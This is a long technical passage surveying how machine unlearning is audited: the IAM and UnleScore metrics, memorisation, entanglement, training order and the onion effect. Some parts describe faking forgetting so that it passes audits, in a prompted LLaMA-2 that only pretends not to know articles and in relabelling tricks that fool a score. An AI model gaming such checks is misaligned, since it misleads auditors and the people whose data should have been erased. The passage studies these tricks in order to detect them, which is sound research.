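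Suppose training raises the average signal from 0 to 4 for one Welsh recording, and from 0 to 1 for another that the model already transcribes well. The standard deviation is 1 throughout. Unlearning then removes a quarter of each rise, leaving signals of 3 and 0.75. The ordinary likelihood ratio (trained on versus never seen) is about 55 for the first recording and 1.3 for the second. An auditor who took these ratios to measure how much the model retained would conclude that it had kept far more of the first recording, although it kept three quarters of the rise in both.

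Tests that train no new models for the record in question also tend to misclassify a record as trained on when the model would handle it well even without training on it, which falsely suggests under-unlearning. Such records are common. Wang and colleagues examined 30,000 training images and found that 27.5% received an average confidence of at least 0.9 from models that had never trained on them.

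After unlearning, an auditor must also distinguish between forgotten, retained and never-seen records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that on CIFAR-100 these three groups overlap heavily when compared by their full lists of output probabilities from before and after unlearning. The paper instead uses the model's confidence in the correct label. This confidence should change more for forgotten records than for retained ones, and should generally be higher for both than for records the model never saw. IAM also starts from the confidence in the correct label.

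### From three confidences to one score

IAM measures where the unlearned model's confidence in the correct answer falls between that of a shadow model that never trained on the record and that of the original model.

Take a photograph to which the shadow model gives a confidence of 0.60, the original model 0.99 and the unlearned model 0.90. IAM first transforms each confidence p into a response

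r = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The three responses are 0.67, 4.60 and 2.25. Like the rescaling in U-LiRA, this transformation spreads out confidences close to 1. On the raw scale, 0.90 is 77% of the way from 0.60 to 0.99, but on the new scale it is only 40% of the way.

IAM then places a number of levels, m, at equal distances between the shadow response and the original response:

r_i = (m − i)/(m − 1) × r_shadow + (i − 1)/(m − 1) × r_original.

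With five levels, the responses are 0.67, 1.65, 2.64, 3.62 and 4.60. They stand in for models that have fitted the record to different degrees, so the auditor doesn't have to train those models. IAM drops the last level because its response equals the original model's, whichever shadow model the auditor uses.

A different shadow model would have given a somewhat different response, so each level needs a distribution instead of a single value. IAM uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. For a level with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that a random draw falls below x is

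F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − α)/β)), where β = σ√6/π and α = μ − 0.577β.

IAM estimates the standard deviation separately at each level, but for brevity this example uses 0.5 throughout, which makes β about 0.39. Setting x to the unlearned model's response, 2.25, gives the probability that this response exceeds a typical one at each level.

| Level | Mean response | Probability that 2.25 is higher | Weight |
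|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.00 | 4 |

The score is the weighted average:

(1 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.89 + 3 × 0.22 + 4 × 0.00) / 10 ≈ 0.34.

By this measure, the unlearned model has kept about a third of its fit to the photograph. If its confidence were still 0.99, the score would be 0.98. If its confidence had dropped to the shadow model's 0.60, the score would be 0.06.

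The weights rise because the first levels are noisy. A model that never trained on the photograph has roughly an even chance of beating a random response at level 1, so beating it there shouldn't count for much. With equal weights, a confidence of 0.60 would score 0.14 instead of 0.06.

In practice, Wang and colleagues use 100 levels and a slightly different transformation, −log(ε₁ − log(p + ε₂)), typically with ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.00001. The two constants stop the response from growing without limit as the confidence approaches 1. With the same assumed spread, they would raise the photograph's score from 0.34 to 0.42. For one easy record with a confidence of 0.99, the plain version with 128 shadow models gave 0.31 and the bounded version with a single shadow model gave 0.67, so scores from different versions of IAM aren't comparable.

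With the bounded version, IAM can also use just one shadow model. It can't measure how responses vary between models when there is only one, so it uses the variation in that model's responses across records instead. *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* (2025), the project's code archive, recommends ten shadow models per dataset for a reliable average but allows one for a quick test.

### How well the score tracks partial forgetting

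To test IAM, Wang and colleagues built models for which they could assign each record a true score. They continued training ten shadow models on the original model's training data until their accuracy matched the original's, and saved each model at 20 equally spaced points. They gave every training record a true score of 1/20 at the first point, 2/20 at the second, and so on up to 1.

They then checked whether IAM put the records in the right order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. IAM scored 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.71 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.25 and 0.64 for LiRA with the same single shadow model. A newer attack called RMIA scored −0.36 on CIFAR-10, so it tended to put records in the wrong order. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, IAM scored only 0.26, but no other method did better.

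These correlations may understate IAM's accuracy, because the true scores assume that a model learns every record at the same pace. Halfway through the extra training, a typical photograph of a cat and an unusual one both have a true score of 0.5, even if the model fitted the first long ago and has barely begun to fit the second. The test is also easier for IAM in one respect, because the models move from the shadow model's behaviour towards the original's, which is the path IAM interpolates. Finally, the tested models were learning records, and unlearning may not follow the same path in reverse.

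The score separates removed records from retained ones more accurately when the model generalises poorly. Wang and colleagues retrained models without 500 random records and measured how well IAM distinguished those records from retained ones. The AUC was 0.91 on CIFAR-100, 0.67 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on Purchase, where the original models' test accuracies were 72%, 94% and 95% respectively. If a model handles a record well without training on it, training on it leaves little trace to detect. An audit of a speech recogniser could therefore separate removed from retained recordings more accurately in Welsh than in English only because the recogniser generalises less well to Welsh.

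Training the shadow models on mismatched data reduced performance less. When the researchers used CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes and many newer photographs, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.67 to 0.65 and the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.47.

IAM also detected fake forgetting in a language model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on BBC news articles. They then left its weights unchanged and put a prompt before each supposedly forgotten passage, telling the model to respond as if it didn't know the articles. The passages scored 0.90 on average, about the same as retained ones. But in a model retrained without them, the passages still scored 0.33, so a cutoff near 0, which suits an image classifier, would have wrongly flagged the retrained model.

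### Seven methods on one scale

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues removed one whole class at a time, repeating this for ten classes with ten random seeds each. Three of the methods were fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent and selective synaptic dampening (SSD). The other four were:

- Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights and uses an estimate of each weight's importance to the retained data to decide how much.
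- Forsaken, which learns a set of changes to the network's neurons that removes its memory of the forgotten records.
- L-Codec, which uses the curvature of the loss to update only the weights most closely tied to the forgotten records.
- Boundary unlearning, which shifts the borders between classes to imitate a retrained model.

The average scores for forgotten and retained records were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, forgotten | CIFAR-100, retained | Purchase, forgotten | Purchase, retained |
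|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Forsaken | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| L-Codec | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Boundary unlearning | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| SSD | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Under-unlearning was the more common error. On CIFAR-100, forgotten records scored 0.59 after gradient ascent but 0.01 after retraining, and only Fisher forgetting and SSD came close to retraining. L-Codec made both errors on Purchase. The model stayed more closely fitted to the class it should have forgotten (0.54) than to the classes it should have kept (0.35). A membership test on the forgotten records alone would have missed the error on the kept classes.

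SSD's results show why the retained column matters. On Purchase, SSD removed the forgotten class as thoroughly as retraining did, but the score for retained records fell to 0.50, compared with 0.62 in the retrained reference.

A score of 0.02 or 0.03 in the forgotten columns may come from a model that still recognises the removed class. The shadow models were trained on other photographs from that class, so they can recognise it too, whereas a retrained model is trained without the class and misclassifies every photograph of it. In the worked example, an unlearned model that still gave the photograph a confidence of 0.60 would score only 0.06, even if a retrained model's confidence were close to zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shadow models and the retrained model don't match exactly in this test.

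An IAM score also can't exceed 1, so a retained record that has become easier to identify than before just looks well retained. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that one method, SFTC, strengthened the membership signal of retained records while it weakened the signal of the targeted ones. A gradient-based method often weakened both.

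These results are also averages, even though IAM scores individual records. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) points out that most measures of how closely an unlearned model matches retraining describe whole datasets. Its own measure, DNO, compares the distributions of a record's score after unlearning and after retraining, then averages the gaps over records. An auditor looking for uneven forgetting should keep each record's value.

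### Where the cutoffs come from

Wang and colleagues flag a forgotten record if it scores above 0.1. They count a retained record as over-unlearned if it scores below 1.5 minus the model's test accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 is 1.5 − 0.72 = 0.78. They lower this cutoff as accuracy rises because, when a model generalises well, shadow and original models respond alike, and even undamaged records get lower scores.

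The value 1.5 has no theoretical basis. The researchers tried seven values between 1 and 2 on retrained models and kept the one that best separated proper unlearning from over-unlearning. Even in the retrained reference, where no unlearning method was applied, retained records average 0.81, only 0.03 above the cutoff, with a reported standard deviation of 0.16.

The worked example helps explain the shortfall. An easier photograph might get a confidence of 0.98 from the shadow model and 0.99 from the original. With the same assumed spread of 0.5, it would score 0.78 if the model retained it perfectly and 0.26 if the model forgot it perfectly, compared with 0.98 and 0.06 for the first photograph. Its scores stay away from both ends of the scale because its two levels are so close that their distributions overlap. Under the CIFAR-100 cutoffs, it would trigger a false alarm after being forgotten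 and narrowly avoid one after being retained.

The same cutoff applies to easy and hard groups. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes 94% of English test recordings correctly and 72% of Welsh ones, and 90% of the test recordings are English. Overall accuracy is 91.8%, so the formula sets the cutoff for retained recordings at about 0.58. The formula would give 0.78 for Welsh alone. A retained Welsh recording whose score fell from 0.81 to 0.60 would pass the overall cutoff, although it lost about a quarter of its score.

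It is safer to compare each record's score with the same record's score in a retrained model. Measured this way, the average harm to retained CIFAR-100 records was 0.81 − 0.71 = 0.10 for L-Codec and 0.01 for gradient ascent. But this comparison requires a retrained model, and IAM's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need one.

### Some classes are forgotten less completely than others

The most direct comparison of groups comes from the 2024 version. UnleScore needs no shadow models because it compares each record with never-seen records. It averages two numbers: how far the model's confidence on the record has fallen relative to its confidence on never-seen records, and how unusual that change is compared with the changes for never-seen records. A high UnleScore means that the model has forgotten the record, so the scale is the reverse of IAM's.

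The researchers removed each of the first ten classes in turn from five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and collections of shopping, hospital and location records. They set a cutoff on UnleScore that at most one in 100,000 retained records could pass, then measured the share of forgotten records that passed it. A high share is good because it means the forgotten records clearly stand apart from the retained ones.

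The share varied considerably between classes for gradient ascent, Forsaken, SSD, Fisher forgetting and L-Codec. It was more even for fine-tuning and boundary unlearning, but still differed between classes on some datasets, including CIFAR-10. Almost every method did better on cats than on the other CIFAR-10 classes. Removing half of a class instead of all of it led to the same conclusion. The differences came mostly from the methods, since retraining averaged at least 99.98% on four of the five datasets and so could hardly vary between classes there.

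The AUC did not show this unevenness. When a method removes a whole class, even a modest loss of confidence can place nearly all of that class's records above nearly all the retained ones, giving an AUC close to 1. On CIFAR-10, gradient ascent and Forsaken had similar average AUCs, 0.9994 and 0.9856, but their shares at the strict cutoff were 75% and 10%. Two classes could differ just as much at that cutoff and still have nearly the same AUC.

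Under the strict cutoff, a single unusual retained image can lower the result for a whole class. Removing one class from the CIFAR-10 training data leaves about 27,000 retained images, and one in 100,000 of those is less than one image, so the test counts only forgotten images that score above every retained image. The researchers also reported the class results relative to each method's best class, which shows that forgetting was uneven but not how much of the worst class remained.

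Whole classes are also the easy case. When the researchers removed 500 random records instead, retraining scored 59% on CIFAR-100 at the strict cutoff, while the best approximate method, fine-tuning, scored 0.5%. On CIFAR-10 even retraining scored only 14%, so the measure misses most scattered deletions there. Requests from individuals probably resemble scattered deletions more than the removal of a whole class.

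### A later deletion can undo an earlier one

Deletion requests arrive at different times, so the 2024 study also tested requests made one after another. On CIFAR-10, each method removed airplanes first, then cars, birds, cats and deer. After each step, the study measured how well the model had forgotten the airplanes.

Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, L-Codec and boundary unlearning all scored above 30% at the strict cutoff after the first step. The scores for airplanes dropped markedly when cars were removed, then rose again when birds, cats and deer were removed. Retraining stayed nearly perfect throughout.

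The researchers attribute the drop to similarity. Airplanes and cars share textures, and removing cars may have damaged the features that distinguished the two. If so, a deletion request from one group can weaken the earlier deletion of a similar group. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Cars were both the most similar class in the queue and the second to be removed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of order. Gradient ascent also declined sharply after the second request on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the order of the requests, or the repeated use of the method, may also matter.

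The whole model got worse as fewer classes remained, and the researchers think this damage pushed the airplanes' scores back up. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the model had become better at forgetting. Whatever the cause, a test run just after a deletion is a poor guide to the state of that record several deletions later.

### Forgetting disguised by new labels

A developer could try to get a good score without removing anything. In a 2024 experiment, researchers relabelled all the airplanes in CIFAR-10 as cars and fine-tuned the original model on them. The model's confidence in "airplane" fell, and the airplanes' UnleScores rose above those of the retained classes, as they would after real unlearning. In a second version, the researchers gave the airplanes random labels.

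Both tricks were detectable from the retained records. When airplanes were relabelled as cars, the model got worse at recognising real cars and at telling them from other classes. The scores of the retained cars should have clustered together but were spread over a wide range. Random labels didn't harm any one class in particular, but a small set of retained images had scores far from the rest.

A trick that damaged no retained records would pass this check, so the check detects careless disguise more reliably than incomplete removal. Confusing airplanes with cars isn't suspicious in itself, because a model retrained without airplanes might do the same. According to *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025), a model retrained without a class tends to assign that class's images to similar classes. The warning sign is the harm to images of real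 cars, which nobody asked to have removed.

### Why Fisher forgetting failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2025

The two versions of the work disagree about several methods. For whole-class removal on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | 2024: share passing the strict cutoff | 2024: AUC | 2025: IAM score of forgotten records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.45% | 1.00 | 0.58 |
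| L-Codec | 46.02% | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Boundary unlearning | 44.37% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| SSD | 25.35% | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.12% | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Forsaken | 9.79% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.04% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Gradient ascent went from the best approximate method to joint worst, possibly because the measure changed. Suppose ascent lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 on every airplane and leaves it at 0.99 on every other image. Confidence then separates the airplanes perfectly from the other images, so the 2024 measure gives ascent a perfect score. But if a shadow model's confidence on the airplanes would be 0.60, IAM gives them 0.34, because much of the model's fit to them remains. Wang and colleagues warned more generally in 2025 that measures based on ranking ignore how complete the unlearning is.

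Fisher forgetting moved the other way, and the change of measure can't explain it. Its 2024 AUC of 0.50 means that the removed airplane images looked no more forgotten than the images that stayed. In the 2025 results, though, forgotten images were at 0.00 and retained ones at 0.66. Any sensible ranking would detect a gap that large, and in 2024 UnleScore gave every other method an AUC above 0.9 on the same task.

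In 2024, the researchers suggested that their own implementation might have hurt performance. Full Fisher forgetting needs a lot of memory, so they had used an estimate of each weight's importance that needed less. Yet the 2025 paper describes the same estimate in the same words, with the same network and the same split of the CIFAR-10 data. If that description is accurate, the estimate alone can't have caused the failure.

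The most likely remaining explanations are a different amount of noise or a correction to the code. Too little noise would leave the airplane class intact, too much would damage every class alike, and either could produce an AUC of 0.50. Neither description of the method gives the noise setting, so the cause remains unknown. The reversal is a reason to audit the model a developer has produced, since a good published result for "Fisher forgetting" may not apply to another team's version of it.

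## Why are some groups' records harder to remove than others'?

A model can handle a common record by learning from similar ones, but it often has to fit a rare record individually, which leaves an unlearning method more to undo. This is the best-supported reason why small groups' records can be harder to remove, but the difficulty also depends on how closely the forgotten records resemble the retained ones, how the developer tunes the method, and when the model learned the records. The answer also depends on what "hard" means, because a model can still get a record right after unlearning even if that record left almost no trace of its own.

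### Rare records leave larger traces

If thousands of training recordings contain a common phrase, a speech recogniser can transcribe any one of them by learning from the others. If only one recording contains a certain dialect word, the recogniser has to learn the word from that recording. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls this memorisation. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give the formal version, which compares models trained with and without the record:

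memorisation = Pr[correct | trained with the record] − Pr[correct | trained without it].

The probabilities are taken over many training runs. Suppose 99% of models trained on the recording of the common phrase transcribe it correctly, compared with 97% of models trained without it. The recording's memorisation score is the difference, 0.02. For the dialect recording, the figures might be 95% and 20%, which gives a score of 0.75.

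When one record is deleted, this score is also the drop in accuracy that perfect unlearning would produce on that record, because the reference for perfect unlearning is a model retrained without it. If an approximate method achieves 60% of the required drop for both recordings, accuracy on the common phrase ends up less than one percentage point above the retrained model's, and accuracy on the dialect recording ends up 30 points above it.

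Developers may not be able to prevent memorisation without losing accuracy. Feldman argues that many datasets have a long tail of rare cases, and that a model may have to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. If the model memorises the first speaker who uses the dialect word, the next speaker who uses it benefits. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later theorem with the same conclusion for records that are the only ones in their subgroup.

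Estimating one record's memorisation score directly, to within about 0.1, takes on the order of 100 training runs without that record, or five million runs for a dataset of 50,000 records. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained models on random subsets of the data, so that each model served as a run "with" the records it saw and "without" the rest. A significant fraction of examples had high scores in every dataset they tried except MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

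Zhao and colleagues tested whether memorised records are harder to unlearn. From each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they built three forget sets of 3,000 images, one with the lowest memorisation scores, one with the highest and one with scores nearest 0.5. For each unlearning method, they measured how far the model's accuracy differed from the retrained reference's on the forget set, the retain set and test data. They then subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the results. A perfect match gives 1, while gaps of 20, 5 and 5 percentage points give 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.72.

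Most methods scored worse the more memorised the forget set was. On the least memorised images, even the original model with no unlearning did well, since retraining would hardly have changed its answers. Relabelling methods, which train the model to give wrong answers on the forget set, showed the opposite pattern. They over-forgot the least memorised images, pushing accuracy on them below that of the retrained reference model.

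### Small groups are often exposed before any deletion

If models memorise more of a small group's records, membership inference should work better on that group even before unlearning. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and Their Countermeasures*, tested this on census, criminal-justice and hospital records. They compared gender or racial groups only among people with the same label, such as the same income bracket.

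The attack was more accurate on the smaller group in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap was in the census data, where the attack was right 69.8% of the time for a racial group with 495 records and 57.3% for one with 5,111. Its accuracy on the whole dataset was 54.1%, so the average greatly understated the risk to the smaller group. But ten of the twelve gaps were 2.5 percentage points or less.

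Group size wasn't the only cause. In the one exception, the larger group was more exposed, and the model's outputs for the two gender groups were distributed very differently. The evidence linking exposure to memorisation is also mixed. Zhong and colleagues estimated how much each record influenced the model, and the smaller group had the higher average in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But when they sorted individual records by influence, the attack worked about equally well at every level. They estimated influence without retraining the model, so errors in the estimates may have hidden a link at the level of individual records.

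Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) show in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* that the type of model matters too. They prove that an attacker's best possible advantage on a group equals the difference between the distribution of the model's outputs for the group's training records and the distribution for its unseen records. A model therefore exposes all groups equally if it generalises equally well to them in this strict sense.

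They then trained 200 models of each type on random halves of a census dataset and a Texas hospital dataset. For neural networks with 32 hidden neurons, exposure differed significantly between racial groups in both datasets. For logistic regression, which has much less capacity to fit individual records, they found no significant difference in either. The overall risk was small even for the networks. The attack was right about 50.6% of the time on the census data and 53.3% on the hospital data, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

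Kulynych and colleagues also warn that one common attack overstates how exposed small groups are. The attack uses the loss cutoff that best separates a group's members from its non-members, and when the group has few records, that cutoff partly fits random variation. Even on models whose outputs did not depend on their training data, the attack showed an advantage of about 4% for a group of 50 records.

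The approximate methods that Naderloui and colleagues tested left the images that were most exposed before unlearning easier to detect than random ones. A highly exposed record isn't necessarily hard to remove, though, since a good method could erase a large trace as completely as a small one. An experiment with rare phone codes tests the link between exposure and difficulty of removal more directly in language models.

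### Forgotten and retained records share features

An unlearning method can't easily erase what a model learned from one record if the model uses the same features for records that must stay. Zhao and colleagues measured this entanglement in the network's internal representations of the images. Their score divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between them:

entanglement = (spread of retain set + spread of forget set) / ½(d_retain² + d_forget²),

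where each d is the distance from that set's centre to the centre of all the data. If both spreads are 4, the retain set's centre coincides with the overall centre and the forget set's centre is 2 units away, the score is 8/2 = 4. If the forget set's centre is only 0.2 units away, the score is 400.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement. Every method did worse on the high set than on the low one, and the drop was largest for relabelling methods. The researchers suggest that when a method trains the model to give a wrong answer for a forgotten image, the model also starts giving that answer for nearby retained images.

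The experiment doesn't fully separate entanglement from memorisation. On CIFAR-10, average memorisation was 0.08 in the low-entanglement set and 0.39 in the high-entanglement set, so memorisation alone could explain why most methods did worse on the high-entanglement set. It can't explain the relabelling methods' results, because those methods did better on highly memorised images. Entanglement therefore seems to have a separate effect, at least on these methods.

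Memorisation also seems to matter separately from entanglement. The most memorised forget set had the lowest entanglement of the three memorisation sets, yet it was the hardest for most methods to unlearn. However, these entanglement scores are difficult to interpret because the formula compares only centres. A set of unusual images scattered in all directions can count as highly entangled even if each image is far from its nearest retained neighbour.

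In language models, a fact's entanglement with other facts can make it either harder or easier to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly each fact in the forget set was connected to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After unlearning that trained the model towards generic substitutes for the facts, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25), so better-connected facts tended to be recalled less often. The paper's explanation is that connected facts share weights, and ascent on each fact damages those weights again. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between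 facts, so connectedness is a weak predictor of whether a particular fact will be forgotten.

Shared features can also make a model worse on the records it retains. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models forget invented authors. As a model forgot some of these authors, its answers about the ones it was meant to retain got sharply worse. Its answers about real authors declined less.

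### One stopping point for every record

Developers usually choose one learning rate and one stopping point for the whole forget set. If records are forgotten at different speeds, as Hayes and colleagues found, this choice favours the most common kind of record.

Suppose a forget set has nine English recordings and one Welsh one. The membership signal is 1 above the never-seen level for each English recording and 4 above it for the Welsh one. Each pass of unlearning lowers every signal by 0.1, and the developer stops when the average excess reaches zero. The average starts at 1.3, so this takes 13 passes. By then the English recordings are slightly over-forgotten, at 0.3 below the never-seen level, while the Welsh recording is still 2.7 above it, even though the average is zero.

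Real methods don't lower every signal equally. With the usual classification loss, gradient ascent pushes down the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in that answer. This factor is 0.01 when the confidence is 0.99 and 0.5 when it is 0.5. The score therefore falls slowly at first for a record that the model fits closely, while for one that it has already half forgotten, the score falls faster and faster.

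Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that treating different kinds of records alike makes unlearning worse. They combined 1,000 images each of low, medium and high memorisation into one forget set. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the retain set scored 0.85 when it handled all 3,000 images at once, and 0.94 when it handled the three kinds one after another, with settings tuned at each step. Splitting the set into three random parts lowered the score to 0.71, so smaller batches alone don't explain the gain. The three other methods they tried showed the same pattern. Remedies that adjust the treatment of each record build on this idea.

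### What a model learned last can be slowest to go

Two models trained on the same data in different orders can respond differently to the same unlearning procedure. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved this for a simple linear model trained in two stages, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Each step of gradient ascent on the forget set multiplies part of the initial difference between the two models. If that part grows by 10% a step, it is about 11 times as large after 25 steps. Eventually the models' predictions differ so much that at most one model can be close to the retrained reference.

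Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, in four stages. Three stages taught instruction-following, facts about invented authors, and mathematics, always in that order. The remaining stage taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, and the researchers placed it first, second, third or last. After training, they made every model unlearn the refusals with three methods that use only the forget set.

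Forgetting was usually slowest when the model had learned refusals last. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when refusals were learned first and by 2.9 when they were learned last. In the paper's results table, forgetting was slowest for refusals learned last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, although only one exception is mentioned in the text. Refusals learned last were not followed by training on other material, which might have made them easier to remove.

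Training order could therefore produce differences between groups that are unrelated to the groups themselves. If a company trains its speech recogniser on English first and adds Welsh in a final stage, Welsh recordings may be harder to remove because they were added recently. This extrapolates from refusals to people's records, and the results don't cover methods that also use the retain set. But researchers who compare groups without accounting for training order could wrongly attribute an effect of recency to rarity.

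### The "hardest" records can be the most ordinary ones

*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched for the hardest possible forget set and found relatively few outliers in it, whereas we would expect mostly outliers if rare records were the hardest to remove.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It unlearns a candidate forget set, then changes the candidate to favour records on which the unlearned model's loss stays low. After about 20 rounds, it has a set of records that the model still predicts well after unlearning. The researchers then retrained models from scratch without these records. On CIFAR-10, the retrained models misclassified between 5% and 6% of the images in random forget sets but none in the hardest sets. A membership test classified almost all of the hardest images as training data, although the retrained models had not been trained on them.

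The images that are hardest to unlearn are typical ones, which a model can classify by learning from other images. In a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, a large share of the hardest set showed blonde women, a common and easily learned combination in that data. Leaving the hardest 5% or 10% of CIFAR-100 out of training slightly raised test accuracy, so those images had added little.

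The conflict with Zhao and colleagues is mostly about the word "hard". Take the two recordings from the memorisation example, after a method that achieves 60% of the required drop:

| Share of models that are correct | Common phrase | Dialect word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Retrained without the recording | 97% | 20% |
| Unlearned | 98% | 50% |

The common phrase is harder to remove if "hard" means that the model still gets the recording right, with accuracy of 98% against 50% for the dialect word. But the dialect word is harder when difficulty is measured by how far the model remains from the retrained reference, with a gap of 30 points against one. Fan and colleagues searched by the first standard, and Zhao and colleagues judged by the second.

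The two teams' results agree once both are measured against retraining. Fan and colleagues compared each method with the retrained reference on four measures: error on the forget set, the membership test, and accuracy on retained and test data. For forget sets of 10% of CIFAR-10, the average gaps in percentage points were:

| Method | Relabels? | Random set | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 2.00 | 1.37 |
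| ℓ1-sparse | No | 2.31 | 1.72 |
| SCRUB | No | 9.91 | 0.82 |
| Random labels | Yes | 4.38 | 24.88 |
| SalUn | Yes | 1.89 | 24.51 |
| Boundary shrinking | Yes | 6.84 | 37.22 |

By this standard, the hardest set was easier to remove than a random one for every method that didn't relabel. The relabelling methods failed on it, just as they failed on the least memorised images in the other study. After unlearning with SalUn, which relabels the forget set and updates only the weights most relevant to it, the membership test classified 96% of the hardest images as never seen. The figure for the retrained reference was zero, so the high percentage indicates failure rather than good forgetting.

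Ranking by identifiability can give yet another order, because identifiability also depends on how much the signal varies between models. Suppose one record's signal is 1 above its average in models that never saw the record, with a standard deviation of 2, and another's is 0.5 above, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first signal is further from its average, but by only half a standard deviation, which is weak evidence. The second is five standard deviations away, so its record is easy to identify.

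For an erasure request, distance from the reference and identifiability matter more than whether the model still gets the record right, since it may have learned to do so from other people's data. The search by Fan and colleagues is better at revealing methods that over-forget typical records than at finding people who are left exposed by incomplete unlearning.

### Removing the most exposed records exposes others

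A record's exposure depends on which other records are in the training data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how easily a membership test could identify each image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, mostly atypical or mislabelled ones, and trained new models on the other 45,000.

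With the full dataset, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the test identified 1.5% of the training images overall but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. Removing the 5,000 most exposed images raised that 0.1% to 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest ones, had almost no such effect, so the smaller dataset didn't cause the increase.

Carlini and colleagues traced the effect to close neighbours. They examined the ten images without duplicates whose exposure had risen most. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's advantage over guessing on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing only the 25 images that most influenced each one raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. The same procedure raised it by only 0.08 for ten random images.

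Because these models were retrained from scratch, even perfect unlearning would have the same effect. If several speakers of a rare dialect delete their recordings, the last remaining speaker may become the new outlier. Carlini and colleagues tested images rather than demographic groups, but the effect requires only a few similar records that protect one another. They also point out that someone could choose deletions to make a particular person easier to identify.

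The onion effect is another reason later deletions can make an audit out of date. According to *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorisation research, an audit finds the outermost layer of records, which are the easiest to attack at that moment but not necessarily the most memorised.

### Predicting difficulty before unlearning

A developer who knew in advance which records would be hard to remove could treat them differently or retrain the model. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) try to predict this difficulty from a language model's circuits, the connections between its components that matter most for a given answer.

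They first use a search like that of Fan and colleagues to find some records that are easy to unlearn and some that are hard, and extract a typical circuit for each kind. They then compare any other record's circuit with both. If its similarity is s_E to the easy circuit and s_H to the hard one, its difficulty is

(1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)].

A record with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67, which is closer to the hard end. We can compute the score without unlearning that record, but finding the two reference circuits does require trial runs.

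On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, the score separated easy records from hard ones. Cheng and colleagues measured success by how little the model's answers still overlapped with the true ones. Across four methods, success averaged 57.8 on the standard forget set, 43.7 on a set scored as hard and 61.1 on a set scored as easy. Hard records relied more on connections in the model's later layers, close to its output. A record's length had almost no relation to its score.

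This measure gives a better score when a model stops answering correctly, which was also the problem with Fan and colleagues' image results. It matters less here because a model that never trained on an invented author has little basis for answering questions about them. But a model might guess real people's details from similar records, so the score could again rate typical records as hard to remove.

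Difficulty scores also conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with an earlier score, under which a record is hard to remove if small changes to the model's weights barely affect the probability of its text. The correlation was −0.27, so records rated harder on one score were slightly more likely to be rated easier on the other. A developer comparing groups could reach opposite conclusions about which group needed more care, depending on the score used.

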